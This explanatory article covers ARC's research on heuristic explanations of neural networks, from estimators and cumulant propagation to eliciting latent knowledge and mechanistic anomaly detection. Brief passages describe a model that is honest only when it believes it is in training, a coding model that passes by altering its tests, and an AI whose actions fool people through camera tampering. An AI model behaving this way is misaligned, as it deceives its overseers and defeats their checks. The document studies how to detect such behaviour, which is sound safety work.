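# Heuristic explanations of neural network behaviour, and the behaviour that remains unexplained

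## What it means to explain a network's outputs

A heuristic explanation of a neural network is an argument that uses the numbers inside the network to estimate how it behaves. It is weaker than a proof because its conclusion is a best guess that a further argument can overturn. Most of the work on heuristic explanations has come from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. TIME reported that Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to set it up. ARC describes its current work as "outperforming random sampling when it comes to understanding neural network outputs", part of a broader effort to produce formal explanations of network behaviour and use them to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend.

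### Weights, layers and averages

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each of "cat", "dog" and "fox". The network computes the output through neurons that lie between the two. Each neuron multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias outputs 0 for the inputs 0.5 and 3, because its total is −2. For the inputs 3 and 0.5, its total is 5.5, so it outputs 5.5. A neuron's output for a particular input is called its activation. Activations vary with the input, but the weights are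 fixed after training.

Neurons come in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. A network that consists only of such layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. According to the blog post *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a modern AI system has millions of neurons and trillions of connections, with one weight per connection.

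Training sets a network's weights automatically. It starts with random weights, runs the network on examples, and scores each output with a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. If the right answer is 1 and the network outputs 0.7, the squared-error loss is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Accuracy, the fraction of inputs on which the network gives the right answer, is a coarser score.

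Average loss and accuracy are both means of some function of a network's output over a specified distribution of inputs. For accuracy, the function equals 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. The probability that a model does something catastrophic is also a mean of this kind, with a function that equals 1 when the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. Much of what people want to know about a network can therefore be expressed as a mean. There are three ways to support a claim about a mean: running the network on random inputs and averaging the results, proving a bound, or arguing heuristically from the weights.

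### One neuron, sampled and solved

The smallest case is a single ReLU neuron with one input x, a weight of 1 and no bias. Let x follow the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Half the time x is negative and the neuron outputs 0. The other half contributes

mean of ReLU(x) = ∫₀^∞ x · e^(−x²/2) / √(2π) dx = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

The integral takes one line because x · e^(−x²/2) is the derivative of −e^(−x²/2), which rises from −1 to 0 over the range.

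Random sampling, also called Monte Carlo sampling, estimates the same number by averaging many random draws. The number of draws needed depends on the variance of a single draw. The mean of ReLU(x)² is 1/2, so the variance is 1/2 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.341. The average of N draws has a standard error of √(0.341/N), so reducing the error to 0.001 takes about 341,000 draws. One more decimal place takes a hundred times as many, about 34 million. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the general rule that, for a tolerance ε, 1/ε² runs of the network give an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the output.

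Sampling's guarantee is only probabilistic (about one batch of 341,000 in twenty will miss by more than 0.002), but it holds for any network whose output has that variance, whatever goes on inside. A trillion-weight model needs no more draws than the single neuron, although each draw takes far more compute. Sampling works poorly for rare events. If an output turns up once in a billion inputs, 341,000 draws will almost certainly contain no instance of it, and the estimate will be zero. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied probabilities too small to estimate by random sampling.

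### A second layer, where proof and heuristic argument part

For the single neuron, the integral is an exact proof, but larger networks rarely allow one. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes two extremes of proofs about a network's accuracy. A brute-force proof checks every possible input and gives the exact answer, but a network that takes 100 bits has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ inputs to check. A trivial proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network. Proofs between these extremes use some of the network's structure, which makes them shorter than brute force, but they give looser bounds. A proof has to cover every way in which the parts of the network might interact, including interactions that play no role in the behaviour, and each interaction it does not track adds an error term for which it must assume the worst case.

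The problem appears when we add one layer to the example. Two ReLU neurons receive independent standard Gaussian inputs and output h₁ and h₂. A third neuron weights these by +1 and −1 and outputs ReLU(h₁ − h₂). Each first-layer output has variance 0.341, so the difference d = h₁ − h₂ has mean 0, variance 2 × 0.341 ≈ 0.682, and standard deviation of about 0.826. What is the mean output of the third neuron?

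From the mean and variance of d alone, one can prove only that the answer lies between 0 and 0.413. The upper limit is half the standard deviation. The lower limit cannot be raised above 0 because, under some distributions with this mean and variance, d is almost exactly zero nearly all the time and very rarely takes enormous values.

A heuristic argument uses the same two facts but also assumes that d is Gaussian, since nothing so far suggests otherwise. The one-neuron result then applies after rescaling, and the estimate is 0.826 × 0.399 ≈ 0.329. The true value is 1/(2√π) ≈ 0.282, which can still be computed with a longer integral because the network is so small. The estimate is too high by 0.047, roughly the typical error from averaging over 117 random inputs. That is reasonably accurate for a few multiplications, but there is no way to tell from the calculation how large the error is.

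The calculation can be revised to give a better estimate. The difference d is not Gaussian, partly because both inputs are negative a quarter of the time, which makes both first-layer neurons output 0 and d exactly 0. The revised calculation accounts for this by treating d as Gaussian only in the remaining three quarters of cases, where its variance must be 0.682/0.75 ≈ 0.909. The new estimate is 0.75 × 0.953 × 0.399 ≈ 0.285. Its error is about 0.003, and matching that by sampling would take about 26,000 draws. However, this network is a toy, and the observation that improved the estimate was easy to find.

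ARC calls conclusions of this sort "defeasible", meaning that they remain open to revision if someone points out more structure. According to ARC, the underlying problem with proof is that a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For example, mathematicians expect a tenth of the decimal digits of π to be zeros because the digits look uniformly random and nobody has found a pattern that favours one digit over another, but nobody has proved it. A heuristic argument can start by assuming that there is no structure. ARC's general version of this default, the "presumption of independence", treats two quantities as uncorrelated until an argument connects them. This approach gives no guarantee, but ARC hopes that a sufficiently thorough search for structure will lead to a conclusion that no longer changes.

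### Deduction from the weights

ARC calls heuristic estimates "mechanistic" and distinguishes them from sampling as deductive rather than inductive reasoning. In ARC's example, a crude argument puts a network's average output at 0, but the network then outputs 1 on each of a hundred inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator should return 100 divided by the number of possible inputs, or about 0.0001 for 20-bit inputs. It counts the hundred checked cases and keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest, because no fact about the weights yet connects the checked inputs to the unchecked ones. It may return 1 only after there is an explanation of why the network outputs 1 on every input.

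If the network really does output 1 everywhere, sampling easily wins this contest. ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives a reason to forbid the inference anyway, which applies to trained models in particular. Gradient descent has heavily optimised their weights to look good to the people doing the training, and possibly to fool them, so good behaviour on the inputs that people happen to check is poor evidence about behaviour on the others. The prohibition also covers the parts of a model. We can't assume that two neurons rise and fall together in general just because they do so on a hundred inputs.

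The rule allows a mechanistic estimator to run the computation, and even to pick inputs at random. The same essay gives an example using the numbers below 2³⁰ and a function that equals +1 for a number with an even count of prime factors and −1 for one with an odd count. To estimate the function's average by sampling, one evaluates it on m random numbers and divides the sum by m. A mechanistic estimator can evaluate it on the same m numbers but divides the sum by 2³⁰, on the assumption that the values it has not computed average to zero, so the two methods differ only in what they infer about unseen cases. This criterion is still loose. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues acknowledged in December 2026 that "mechanistic" had only an informal definition. They had hoped a stronger conjecture would help them replace it with a formal one,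 but reported that the conjecture had turned out to be very likely false.

An explanation in this sense also need not be understandable to people. ARC expects that the explanation of a large network may be as big as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to humans, and that an algorithm rather than a person would use it to produce an estimate. This differs from the ordinary meaning of "explanation" and from the aim of empirical interpretability, which studies a network's internals by experiment and looks for parts that people can understand, such as features (concepts that activations represent) and circuits (groups of connected neurons that do a recognisable job).

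### Knowing that a network succeeds, and knowing why

The derivation for the single neuron also predicts its mean output when the input distribution changes. If the inputs' standard deviation doubles, the mean doubles to 0.798, because the output scales with the input. If the inputs are instead shifted to centre on −3, the same integral over the shifted curve gives a mean of about 0.0004. A list of 341,000 outputs recorded under the original distribution gives a very reliable estimate of the original mean, 0.399, but it can't be used to predict either new mean because it contains no information about which facts the original mean depended on.

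In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, ARC's executive director, imagines generating random mathematics problems from a simple distribution and giving them to GPT-5.6, an OpenAI language model. Anyone who runs the experiment will find that the model solves the problems at a high rate, but nobody can derive that rate from how the model works. He argues that because people do not know why a network works, they have no idea which changes in its inputs might make it stop working.

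Sampling again under the new conditions is often enough, but it requires knowing what those conditions will be and being able to reproduce them. Christiano gives an example where this fails, a model that tells the truth only when it classifies its situation as training. The model will appear honest in every test it classifies as training. An explanation of its honesty in training would have to mention this classification, and from that one could predict that the honesty will end when the classification changes. Christiano puts the odds of finding such explanations for large models at less than even.

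"Unexplained" can mean two things in this literature. In one sense, it describes a fact about average behaviour that people have measured but cannot derive. GPT-5.6's success rate on the random problems is unexplained in this sense. The gap between 0.329 and 0.282 in the three-neuron network was a very small example, until somebody noticed how often d is exactly zero.

The other sense applies to a single output. Suppose a model writes programs that pass their tests, and a good explanation is that it works out what each program should do and writes code that does it. Once, a program passes because the model has altered the tests. The loss is as low as usual and the output counts as accurate, but the explanation does not cover it. ARC describes such an output as having a low loss "for the wrong reasons".

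The two senses call for different work. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* separates finding an explanation for a behaviour from checking whether a particular instance of the behaviour happened because of that explanation. It names finding the explanation as the main technical risk, since there is no simple intuitive reason to think this is tractable.

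## 2022–2024: Heuristic arguments as a formal notion of explanation

Logicians have defined what counts as a valid proof precisely enough for a computer to check one. Mathematicians often use heuristic arguments, but these have no comparable rules. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) tried to find some in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Most of their paper is about numbers and circuits, with machine learning in a short appendix. Machine learning is relevant because a network's average output, like many quantities in number theory, is precisely defined but very hard to prove anything about. Jenner (2022), in an outside summary titled *ARC paper*, placed heuristic arguments between interpretability and formal verification, because a computer should be able to check them but they don't have to be certain.

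The starting point is the presumption of independence, written as a default estimate for the average of a product:

E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y].

The equation holds exactly when X and Y are uncorrelated. Someone who knows of no connection between them has no reason to guess that the true value is above this figure rather than below it. For two events, the same default is to multiply their probabilities. The mathematician Terence Tao had stated the rule in nearly this form in a 2012 blog post. Christiano and colleagues added the hope that a single general procedure could apply the default, and revise it correctly, across many domains.

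### Twin primes below one million

A twin prime pair is two primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but it is easy to estimate how many lie below a given limit. By the prime number theorem, a number near x is prime with a probability of about 1/ln x. If the primality of x and the primality of x + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability 1/ln² x. Adding this up for every x below one million gives about 6,250 pairs. (The 2022 paper uses the simpler formula N/ln² N. That gives about 5,240, because it treats every number as if primes were as rare around it as they are near one million.)

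The two events are not independent, most obviously because of divisibility by 2. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but x and x + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate doubles. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. The probability that 3 divides neither of two unrelated numbers is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but 3 divides neither x nor x + 2 only when x is one less than a multiple of 3, which happens a third of the time. Correcting for this multiplies the estimate by (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4. Each larger prime lowers it a little further.

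| Fact taken into account | Multiplier | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|---|
| None (independence) | – | 6,250 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,490 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 3/4 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 15/16 | 8,780 |
| Divisibility by 7 | 35/36 | 8,540 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | about 0.966 | 8,250 |

The actual number of pairs is 8,169, so the final estimate is about 80 too high. If each pair occurred independently with its estimated probability, the count would have a standard deviation of about √8,250 ≈ 91, so an error of this size needs no further explanation. The uncorrected estimate is too low by about 24 of its own standard deviations, which chance cannot account for.

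Christiano and colleagues distinguish errors due to chance from an estimate's defeasibility, which is the possibility that further arguments will overturn it. A heuristic argument's probabilities cover only chance. For example, the default also predicts about 6,250 pairs of consecutive primes x and x + 1 below one million, and infinitely many overall with probability 1. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

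Fermat's last theorem needs a longer series of revisions. For fourth powers, the default gives a 2.8% chance that a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Checking the cases where a = 6 and b ≤ 6 lowers this to 2.3%. Any solution in which a and b share a factor is a scaled-up copy of a smaller one, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to 1.4%. The uneven spacing of fourth powers then raises it to 1.7%, and their remainders on division by 5 raise it to 2.2%. For cubes, the default wrongly gives probability 1 that a solution exists. An algebraic identity turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. There are no small solutions, so there are none at all, and the estimate drops to 0.

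### The heuristic estimator

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator by analogy with a proof checker, a program that takes a statement and a purported proof and reports whether the proof establishes the statement, refutes it, or does neither. A heuristic estimator is an efficient program that takes a formally specified number X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and returns an estimate of X, written G(X | π₁, …, πₙ). It has to draw the right conclusion from the arguments it receives, but it does not have to find them. If it receives none, it returns a default estimate.

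The input is a set of arguments because a single heuristic argument, unlike a proof, does not settle the question. Suppose one argument establishes that a circuit outputs 1 only when k intermediate values all equal 1. If each value equals 1 half the time and the values have no apparent connection, the estimated probability that the circuit outputs 1 should be 2⁻ᵏ. If a second argument proves that two of the values are almost always equal, the estimate should roughly double.

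The simplest estimator for circuits ignores arguments and treats the inputs to every gate as independent. In the paper's example, the last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates does, and each earlier gate has an estimated 3/8 chance of outputting 1. The estimated chance that the last gate outputs 1 is therefore 2 × 3/8 × 5/8 ≈ 0.47. The true probability is 0.25, because the two earlier gates share an input and tend to output the same value.

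Random sampling also fits the definition of a heuristic estimator. Christiano and colleagues wanted to exclude it because they were looking for estimates that reveal why a circuit behaves as it does. They compared sampling with proof. If someone scrambles a circuit cryptographically without changing its outputs, sampling works as well as before, but proving efficiently that the circuit always outputs 1 requires undoing the scrambling. A short proof therefore depends on the circuit's structure in a way that sampling does not. They considered the certainty of proofs a separate benefit, and thought an argument could identify the structure responsible for an output without providing certainty.

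They could not turn this distinction into a definition. Banning randomness does not work, because a program could run the circuit on a fixed list of random-looking inputs and reveal just as little about why the circuit outputs what it does.

### Six requirements and an open problem

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have. An estimator that accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and returns the midpoint of the tightest bounds, lacks some of them. Suppose A and B each equal 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything else about them. The tightest bounds on AB are 0 and 1, so the estimate is 1/2, although AB would average 1/4 if A and B were independent fair coin flips. The estimates for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) are also 1/2. Exactly one of the four products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so their sum is 1, but the four estimates add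 up to 2.

Two of the requirements make an estimate behave like an ordinary average and rule out this contradiction. The first is that the estimate of a constant must be that constant. The second, called linearity, is that the estimate of *aX* + *bY* must equal *a* times the estimate of *X* plus *b* times the estimate of *Y*.

The estimator must also respect proofs, because heuristic arguments should be at least as powerful as proofs. If there is a proof that X ≥ 0, some argument based on it must keep the estimate of X at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives. Together with linearity, this requirement forces the estimator to give the same estimate for any two provably equal quantities X and Y, because a proof that X = Y yields proofs that X − Y ≥ 0 and Y − X ≥ 0.

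Adding an irrelevant argument, or repeating or reordering arguments, must not change the estimate. Otherwise the estimate would depend on how someone presents a case as well as on its content. The remaining requirement, the presumption of independence, is that the estimate of XY be the product of the separate estimates if no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related. This lets the estimator give a sensible figure before anyone has analysed how X and Y interact.

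The requirements about irrelevance and independence are informal, because nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all six requirements, and they did not claim that meeting them would make an estimator reasonable.

Their main open problem is to find an estimator G that accepts valid uses of the default and rejects spurious arguments. Given a convincing informal argument that a quantity X is about μ, the estimator accepts it if some formal version of the argument, π, gives G(X | π) = μ. Rejection is harder to define, because nobody has defined "spurious" either. They therefore use cases, such as the number of twin primes, where any large revision would be a major discovery, so an argument that moves the estimate far from μ is probably spurious. In these cases, they require that once the estimator has π, its estimate stays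 close to μ whatever other arguments it receives, including ones chosen to mislead it.

A program could pass a known list of cases by storing the answers, so the authors planned to keep a large private test set. The Cramér model, an existing method from number theory, treats the primes as a random set in which each x appears with probability 1/ln x, but it misses the 32% correction for twin primes. One could let arguments add proven properties of the primes to the model, but then a person could choose properties to reach any conclusion.

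There is some evidence that the default works for many problems in mathematics. Christiano and colleagues sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They advised against taking this figure too seriously. They were judging their own arguments and had no formal standard for detecting spurious ones.

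### How true arguments can mislead

Christiano and colleagues left out the natural requirement that every valid argument bring the estimate closer to the truth, because they do not expect even an ideal estimator to meet it. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, with no reason to expect either value. The estimate of A + B + C is 0, and a proof that A = 1 should raise it to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth. Similarly, in the twin-prime count, the fact about odd numbers changed the estimate from about 1,900 too low to about 4,300 too high.

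Such errors can arise by chance, but someone can also produce them deliberately by choosing which arguments to present. For example, a sum of 10,000 terms, each +1 or −1 with no pattern, will usually be within 200 of zero. A person could calculate every term but present only the 5,000 or so that equal +1. Each calculation presented would be correct, but the estimator keeps its default of 0 for the terms it has not received, so its estimate would climb to about 5,000 and recover only after it received most of the omitted terms. Proven bounds do not have this weakness, because they hold no matter who supplies them or why.

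Allowing an opponent to reply does not solve the problem. Suppose that 3,000 terms equal +2 and 6,000 equal −1, so the total is 0. If one debater presents a +2 each time the other presents a −1, the estimate stands at 3,000 after 3,000 turns each, because each +2 outweighs the −1 presented against it. The paper's own examples are infinite sums with shrinking terms, where the effect never wears off. However many terms the estimator has already received, a further selection can push its estimate arbitrarily high or low. The authors also construct a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1, for which selected arguments can swing the estimate back and forth between these bounds forever.

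An estimator could correct for selection only if it had information about how someone chose the arguments, and the definition provides none. This matters for neural networks because an algorithm that searches for arguments implying a low loss would be selecting them. The authors thought the problem might affect only badly behaved quantities like these sums, but they wrote that their goal would be impossible if a subtler version affected arbitrary quantities.

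### Cumulant propagation and negative squares

The paper's candidate estimator is cumulant propagation. For a circuit of additions and multiplications with Gaussian inputs, it calculates statistics for each value from those of earlier values. The simplest version tracks only means. For a standard Gaussian input z, it estimates the mean of z² as 0 × 0 = 0, when the true mean is 1. Tracking variances and covariances corrects this error. Higher cumulants capture relationships among three or more values that covariances leave out. An argument is a list of cumulants to track, and the algorithm sets all others to zero. Setting these to zero extends the presumption of independence from pairs of values to larger groups.

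The result can be impossible. Suppose X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, and that the covariance of X with Y and the covariance of Y with Z are both 0.9. Nobody has asked the algorithm to track the covariance of X with Z, so it uses 0. Its estimate for the mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then

1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2(0) = −1.2,

although the square of a real number is never negative. The fault lies in the assumed 0. If X and Z both follow Y this closely, their own covariance must be at least 0.62. A better default is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which gives an estimate of 0.42.

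Replacing negative estimates with 0 would be a poor fix. It discards information from the calculation and breaks linearity, since the estimates for the separate terms still add up to −1.2. For covariances, a better solution is to fill in the missing values using the maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes as little as possible beyond the known values. This takes some extra computation.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no fix for higher cumulants that avoids an exponential slowdown. Even with a single variable, the algorithm can estimate a negative mean for a square. Let X have mean 0, variance 1, a fourth cumulant of 100, and third and fifth cumulants of 0. If the algorithm sets the sixth cumulant to 0 as well, it estimates the mean of (100X − X³)² as −9,085. The paper prints −8,485 because it uses 100 instead of 103 for the mean of X⁴. No maximum-entropy distribution exists in this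 case.

Cumulant propagation therefore does not respect proofs, though according to the authors it meets their other five requirements. ARC returned to the method in 2026, applying it to networks with random weights.

### The principle of unpredictable errors

Some estimators satisfy linearity and respect for proofs but still behave unreasonably. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) looked for a further requirement. They started from an informal "principle of unpredictable errors", which says that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The principle comes from Bayesian reasoning, in which a person who expects the next piece of evidence to raise or lower their estimate should change it already.

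Their running example is the sum Y of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. Before it has any proofs, the estimator treats each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 changes the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5, and a proof that the second is 4 changes it back to 90. Given proofs for all twenty digits, the estimator returns the exact sum, 78.

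The simplest formal version of the principle is called iterated estimation. Let Π be a set of arguments and Π′ a subset of it. The requirement is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

The inner expression is the estimate of Y that G would give with all the arguments in Π. The outer G estimates that number using only Π′, and the result must equal G's estimate of Y given Π′. In the example, an estimator that has only the first proof gives 90.5 for Y, so its estimate of what it would return after also receiving the second proof must be 90.5 too.

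A second property, error orthogonality, concerns the error Y − G(Y | Π). It requires that this error have no predictable connection with the program's estimate of any other quantity X:

G((Y − G(Y | Π)) · G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0,

where Π₁ and Π₂ are subsets of Π. If the left side were not zero, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y, and the program should have made that improvement already. For example, let X be the sixth digit of √101. If Π contains the proof of that digit, the error in Y comes entirely from the other nineteen digits, and X is no help in predicting it. If Π does not contain the proof but Π₁ does, there is a connection, because a high first digit makes it more likely that 90 was too low. The condition that Π₁ be a subset of Π excludes this case.

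Christiano and colleagues found both properties appealing but hard to use. A program might satisfy iterated estimation just by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and substituting G(Y | Π′), without any more general ability. Also, every equation that follows from the two properties contains the estimator's own code, so the properties do not determine what the estimator should return for simple inputs, where guidance would most help a designer.

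### Accuracy, and the two problems that counted against it

They then tried replacing the outer G with an ordinary average over a specified distribution D of problems. An estimator f is "X-accurate" if

E[(Y − f(Y)) · X] = 0,

where the average runs over problems Y drawn from D, and X is some easily computed predictor of the answer. The equation means that adding a multiple of X to f would not reduce the average squared error. When X is the constant 1, the estimator only has to be right on average. When X is f itself, the estimator is "self-accurate", and rescaling it would not help.

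For problems of the form Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent standard Gaussians, the estimator f = 3c₂ is right on average because the missing term 2c₁ averages zero. It is also self-accurate. It is not c₁-accurate, because the average of 2c₁ · c₁ is 2 rather than zero. Adding 2c₁ to the estimator would make it exact.

This approach seemed promising because linear regression yields accurate combinations. Given several estimates of the same quantity, regression finds the weighted sum with the smallest average squared error, so adding a multiple of any of the estimates cannot improve the result. Merging arguments would then only require computing the weights.

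Christiano and colleagues first tried this on the average product of n Gaussian variables with mean 0 and known covariances. This problem contains the main difficulty in estimating a circuit's average output, since linearity deals with the additions and leaves the multiplications. An exact formula exists, known as Isserlis' theorem. Divide the variables into pairs in every possible way, multiply the covariances of the pairs, and add up the results. With Σᵢⱼ for the covariance of Zᵢ and Zⱼ, four variables give

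E[Z₁Z₂Z₃Z₄] = Σ₁₂Σ₃₄ + Σ₁₃Σ₂₄ + Σ₁₄Σ₂₃.

Twenty variables can be paired off in 654,729,075 ways. A heuristic argument here is a sum over some of these pairings. Such a sum can be quick to compute even if it has many terms. For example, if the variables are paired only within five groups of four, the sum has 243 terms but equals a product of five three-term sums.

When the covariances are independent standard Gaussians, each such partial sum is right on average and self-accurate. Merging two partial sums is difficult because finding the weights requires knowing how many pairings they share. If they share none, the best weighted combination is their total. If each covers 100 pairings and they share 50, adding them would count the shared pairings twice, and regression gives each a weight of 2/3.

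Christiano and colleagues proved that computing this overlap is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Researchers don't expect to find an efficient algorithm for such problems. The proof translates a logic puzzle into two partial sums, so that the number of shared pairings equals the number of solutions. This result rules out only efficient weighted sums. They conjectured that more complicated accurate merges are also infeasible, and left open whether approximate accuracy is always achievable. They also found a randomised method that works when the arguments do not overlap too strongly.

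The second problem concerned the permanent of a matrix, which is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row, with no two from the same column. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad + bc. Larger permanents are extremely hard even to approximate. One simple estimate uses only the row totals, another only the column totals, and a third only the grand total. All three presume independence for everything else.

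Regression can merge these estimates accurately, but the merged estimate can be negative even when every entry of the matrix is positive. For 2 × 2 matrices with independent standard Gaussian entries, the weights are 0.8 for each of the row and column estimates and −0.4 for the grand-total estimate. The matrix with rows (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) has permanent 10 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.01. Its row and column estimates are each 1.01, and its grand-total estimate is 13.26. The merged estimate is therefore 0.8 × 2.02 − 0.4 × 13.26 ≈ −3.7.

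Christiano and colleagues could accept a bad first estimate, but they wanted a natural way to correct it once someone points out that the entries are positive, and they knew of none that kept the estimator accurate. For positive matrices, another natural way to merge the estimates is to multiply the row and column estimates and divide by the grand-total estimate. This treats the row and column adjustments as independent and always gives a positive answer (about 0.08 for this matrix). However, it is not accurate over any natural distribution of matrices, so requiring accuracy would exclude an estimator that follows directly from the presumption of independence.

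The multiplicative merge can also fail. When the 2022 paper applied it to a sum over cycles in a graph, it did worse than the crudest estimate if a few very large weights dominated. Christiano and colleagues found a correlation they had overlooked, and correcting for it typically made the estimate significantly better. They hoped revision would generally work this way, but they had to notice the correlation themselves and had no formal rule for choosing the correction.

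After these two problems, Christiano and colleagues stopped using accuracy to formalise the principle of unpredictable errors and left open how to formalise it. Nobody appears to have published a satisfactory formal version since, or an estimator with all the properties on the 2022 list. ARC had meanwhile begun to treat a heuristic argument as a model of how a network's internal activations are distributed. Such a model gives an estimate for any quantity that depends on the activations, so it serves as an estimator that has already been given its arguments.

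## From 2022: Detecting outputs produced for an unusual reason

ARC wanted a formal notion of explanation largely because of a problem it had described in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In the paper's hypothetical example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A trained network takes the camera's current view and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video that the camera will record. A search procedure tries many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it while the camera shows a fake diamond or a false picture. The predicted video is the same in both cases, and the sequences are too complicated for people to follow.

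In some sense the predictor has the missing information, since it correctly predicts what a tampered camera will show. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report such information. The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" in simple situations where people know the answer. Two very different reporters would answer all of these questions correctly. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's internal state into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. Both give the same answers whenever people are right, so they have the same training loss, and gradient descent might find either. When the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe.

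Christiano, Cotra and Xu repeatedly proposed a training strategy and then constructed a situation in which it would fail. ARC wrote in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that it could describe such a failure for every strategy it had thought of. By November 2022, ARC had moved almost entirely to mechanistic anomaly detection, which replaces the question "Is the diamond there?" with "Does the diamond appear on camera for the usual reason?"

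### Testing an output against the usual explanation

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets out the method. The method starts with trusted data, a collection of situations in which the diamond appears safe and really is. It then looks for a heuristic explanation of why the predictor so often predicts a diamond on camera. For a predictor that simulates physics, the explanation might be that the camera picks up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same over time. When the predictor also predicts a diamond for a new input, the method tests whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction, and flags the input if it does not.

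Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The image stays the same because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the usual explanation fails. ARC argues that it would fail even if the replica matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, but here the robber designed a very large disturbance to leave their arrangement unchanged. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while this method looks for unusual processing, which can occur on an ordinary input and be absent on a strange one.

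ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through an example in the game of life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by fixed rules at each step. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one square down and one to the right after four steps. In the example, scientists can observe only two cells, A and B, which are 25 squares apart on a diagonal. Each is alive on 0.1% of steps. If the two were independent, B would be alive exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but the scientists see this on 0.01%. They train a network to generate realistic observations, and it happens to do this by filling a grid at random and running the rules.

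A heuristic argument that treats all cells as independent predicts no connection between A and B. A better argument adds a series of events in which the random starting grid contains a glider on the diagonal, nothing blocks it, and it crosses A and then B 100 steps later. This raises the estimate to about 0.004%, which is still too low, partly because the argument leaves out gliders that form after the start. For a new case, the method checks whether such a glider was present and had a clear path. If two separate gliders hit A and B at the right times instead, the method flags the case because no single glider crossed both.

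A real network would have many reasons for one behaviour, and tampering might be among them with a tiny probability, even on the trusted data. ARC therefore proposes choosing a threshold ε larger than the total probability of all the bad reasons. The method considers every part of the explanation that still accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on the trusted data, and flags a new case if any such part fails to account for it. Suppose ε is 1%, and the diamond appears safe in 70% of trusted cases because nobody tries to steal it, in 29.9% because a lock holds, and in 0.1% because of tampering. If the explanation leaves out tampering, it still covers 99.9% of trusted cases, so the method flags a new case of tampering. If it leaves out the lock, it covers only 70.1%, which is below the required 99%. Every acceptable part therefore includes the lock, and the method accepts a new case in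 which the lock holds.

This procedure goes wrong if the normal behaviour has very many small causes. If ε is one in a billion and there are a billion equally important causes, the method can drop any one of them, so it will flag normal cases. ARC considered this manageable. The procedure also goes wrong if one can divide the explanation arbitrarily. Any new case has some property that is rare in the trusted data. An argument restricted to cases without that property would explain nearly all the trusted data but not the new case, so the method would flag everything. ARC hoped to prevent this by fixing one explanation and only allowing its existing pieces to be removed. It thought this could work for cumulant propagation, but it had no algorithm for networks in general.

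### Mechanisms that might be impossible to tell apart

The method also assumes that an efficient algorithm can distinguish the usual mechanism from a different one. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* looks for a counterexample in number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a random number a below n and dividing aⁿ by n. If n is prime, the remainder is always a. Most composite numbers fail the test after a few tries, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

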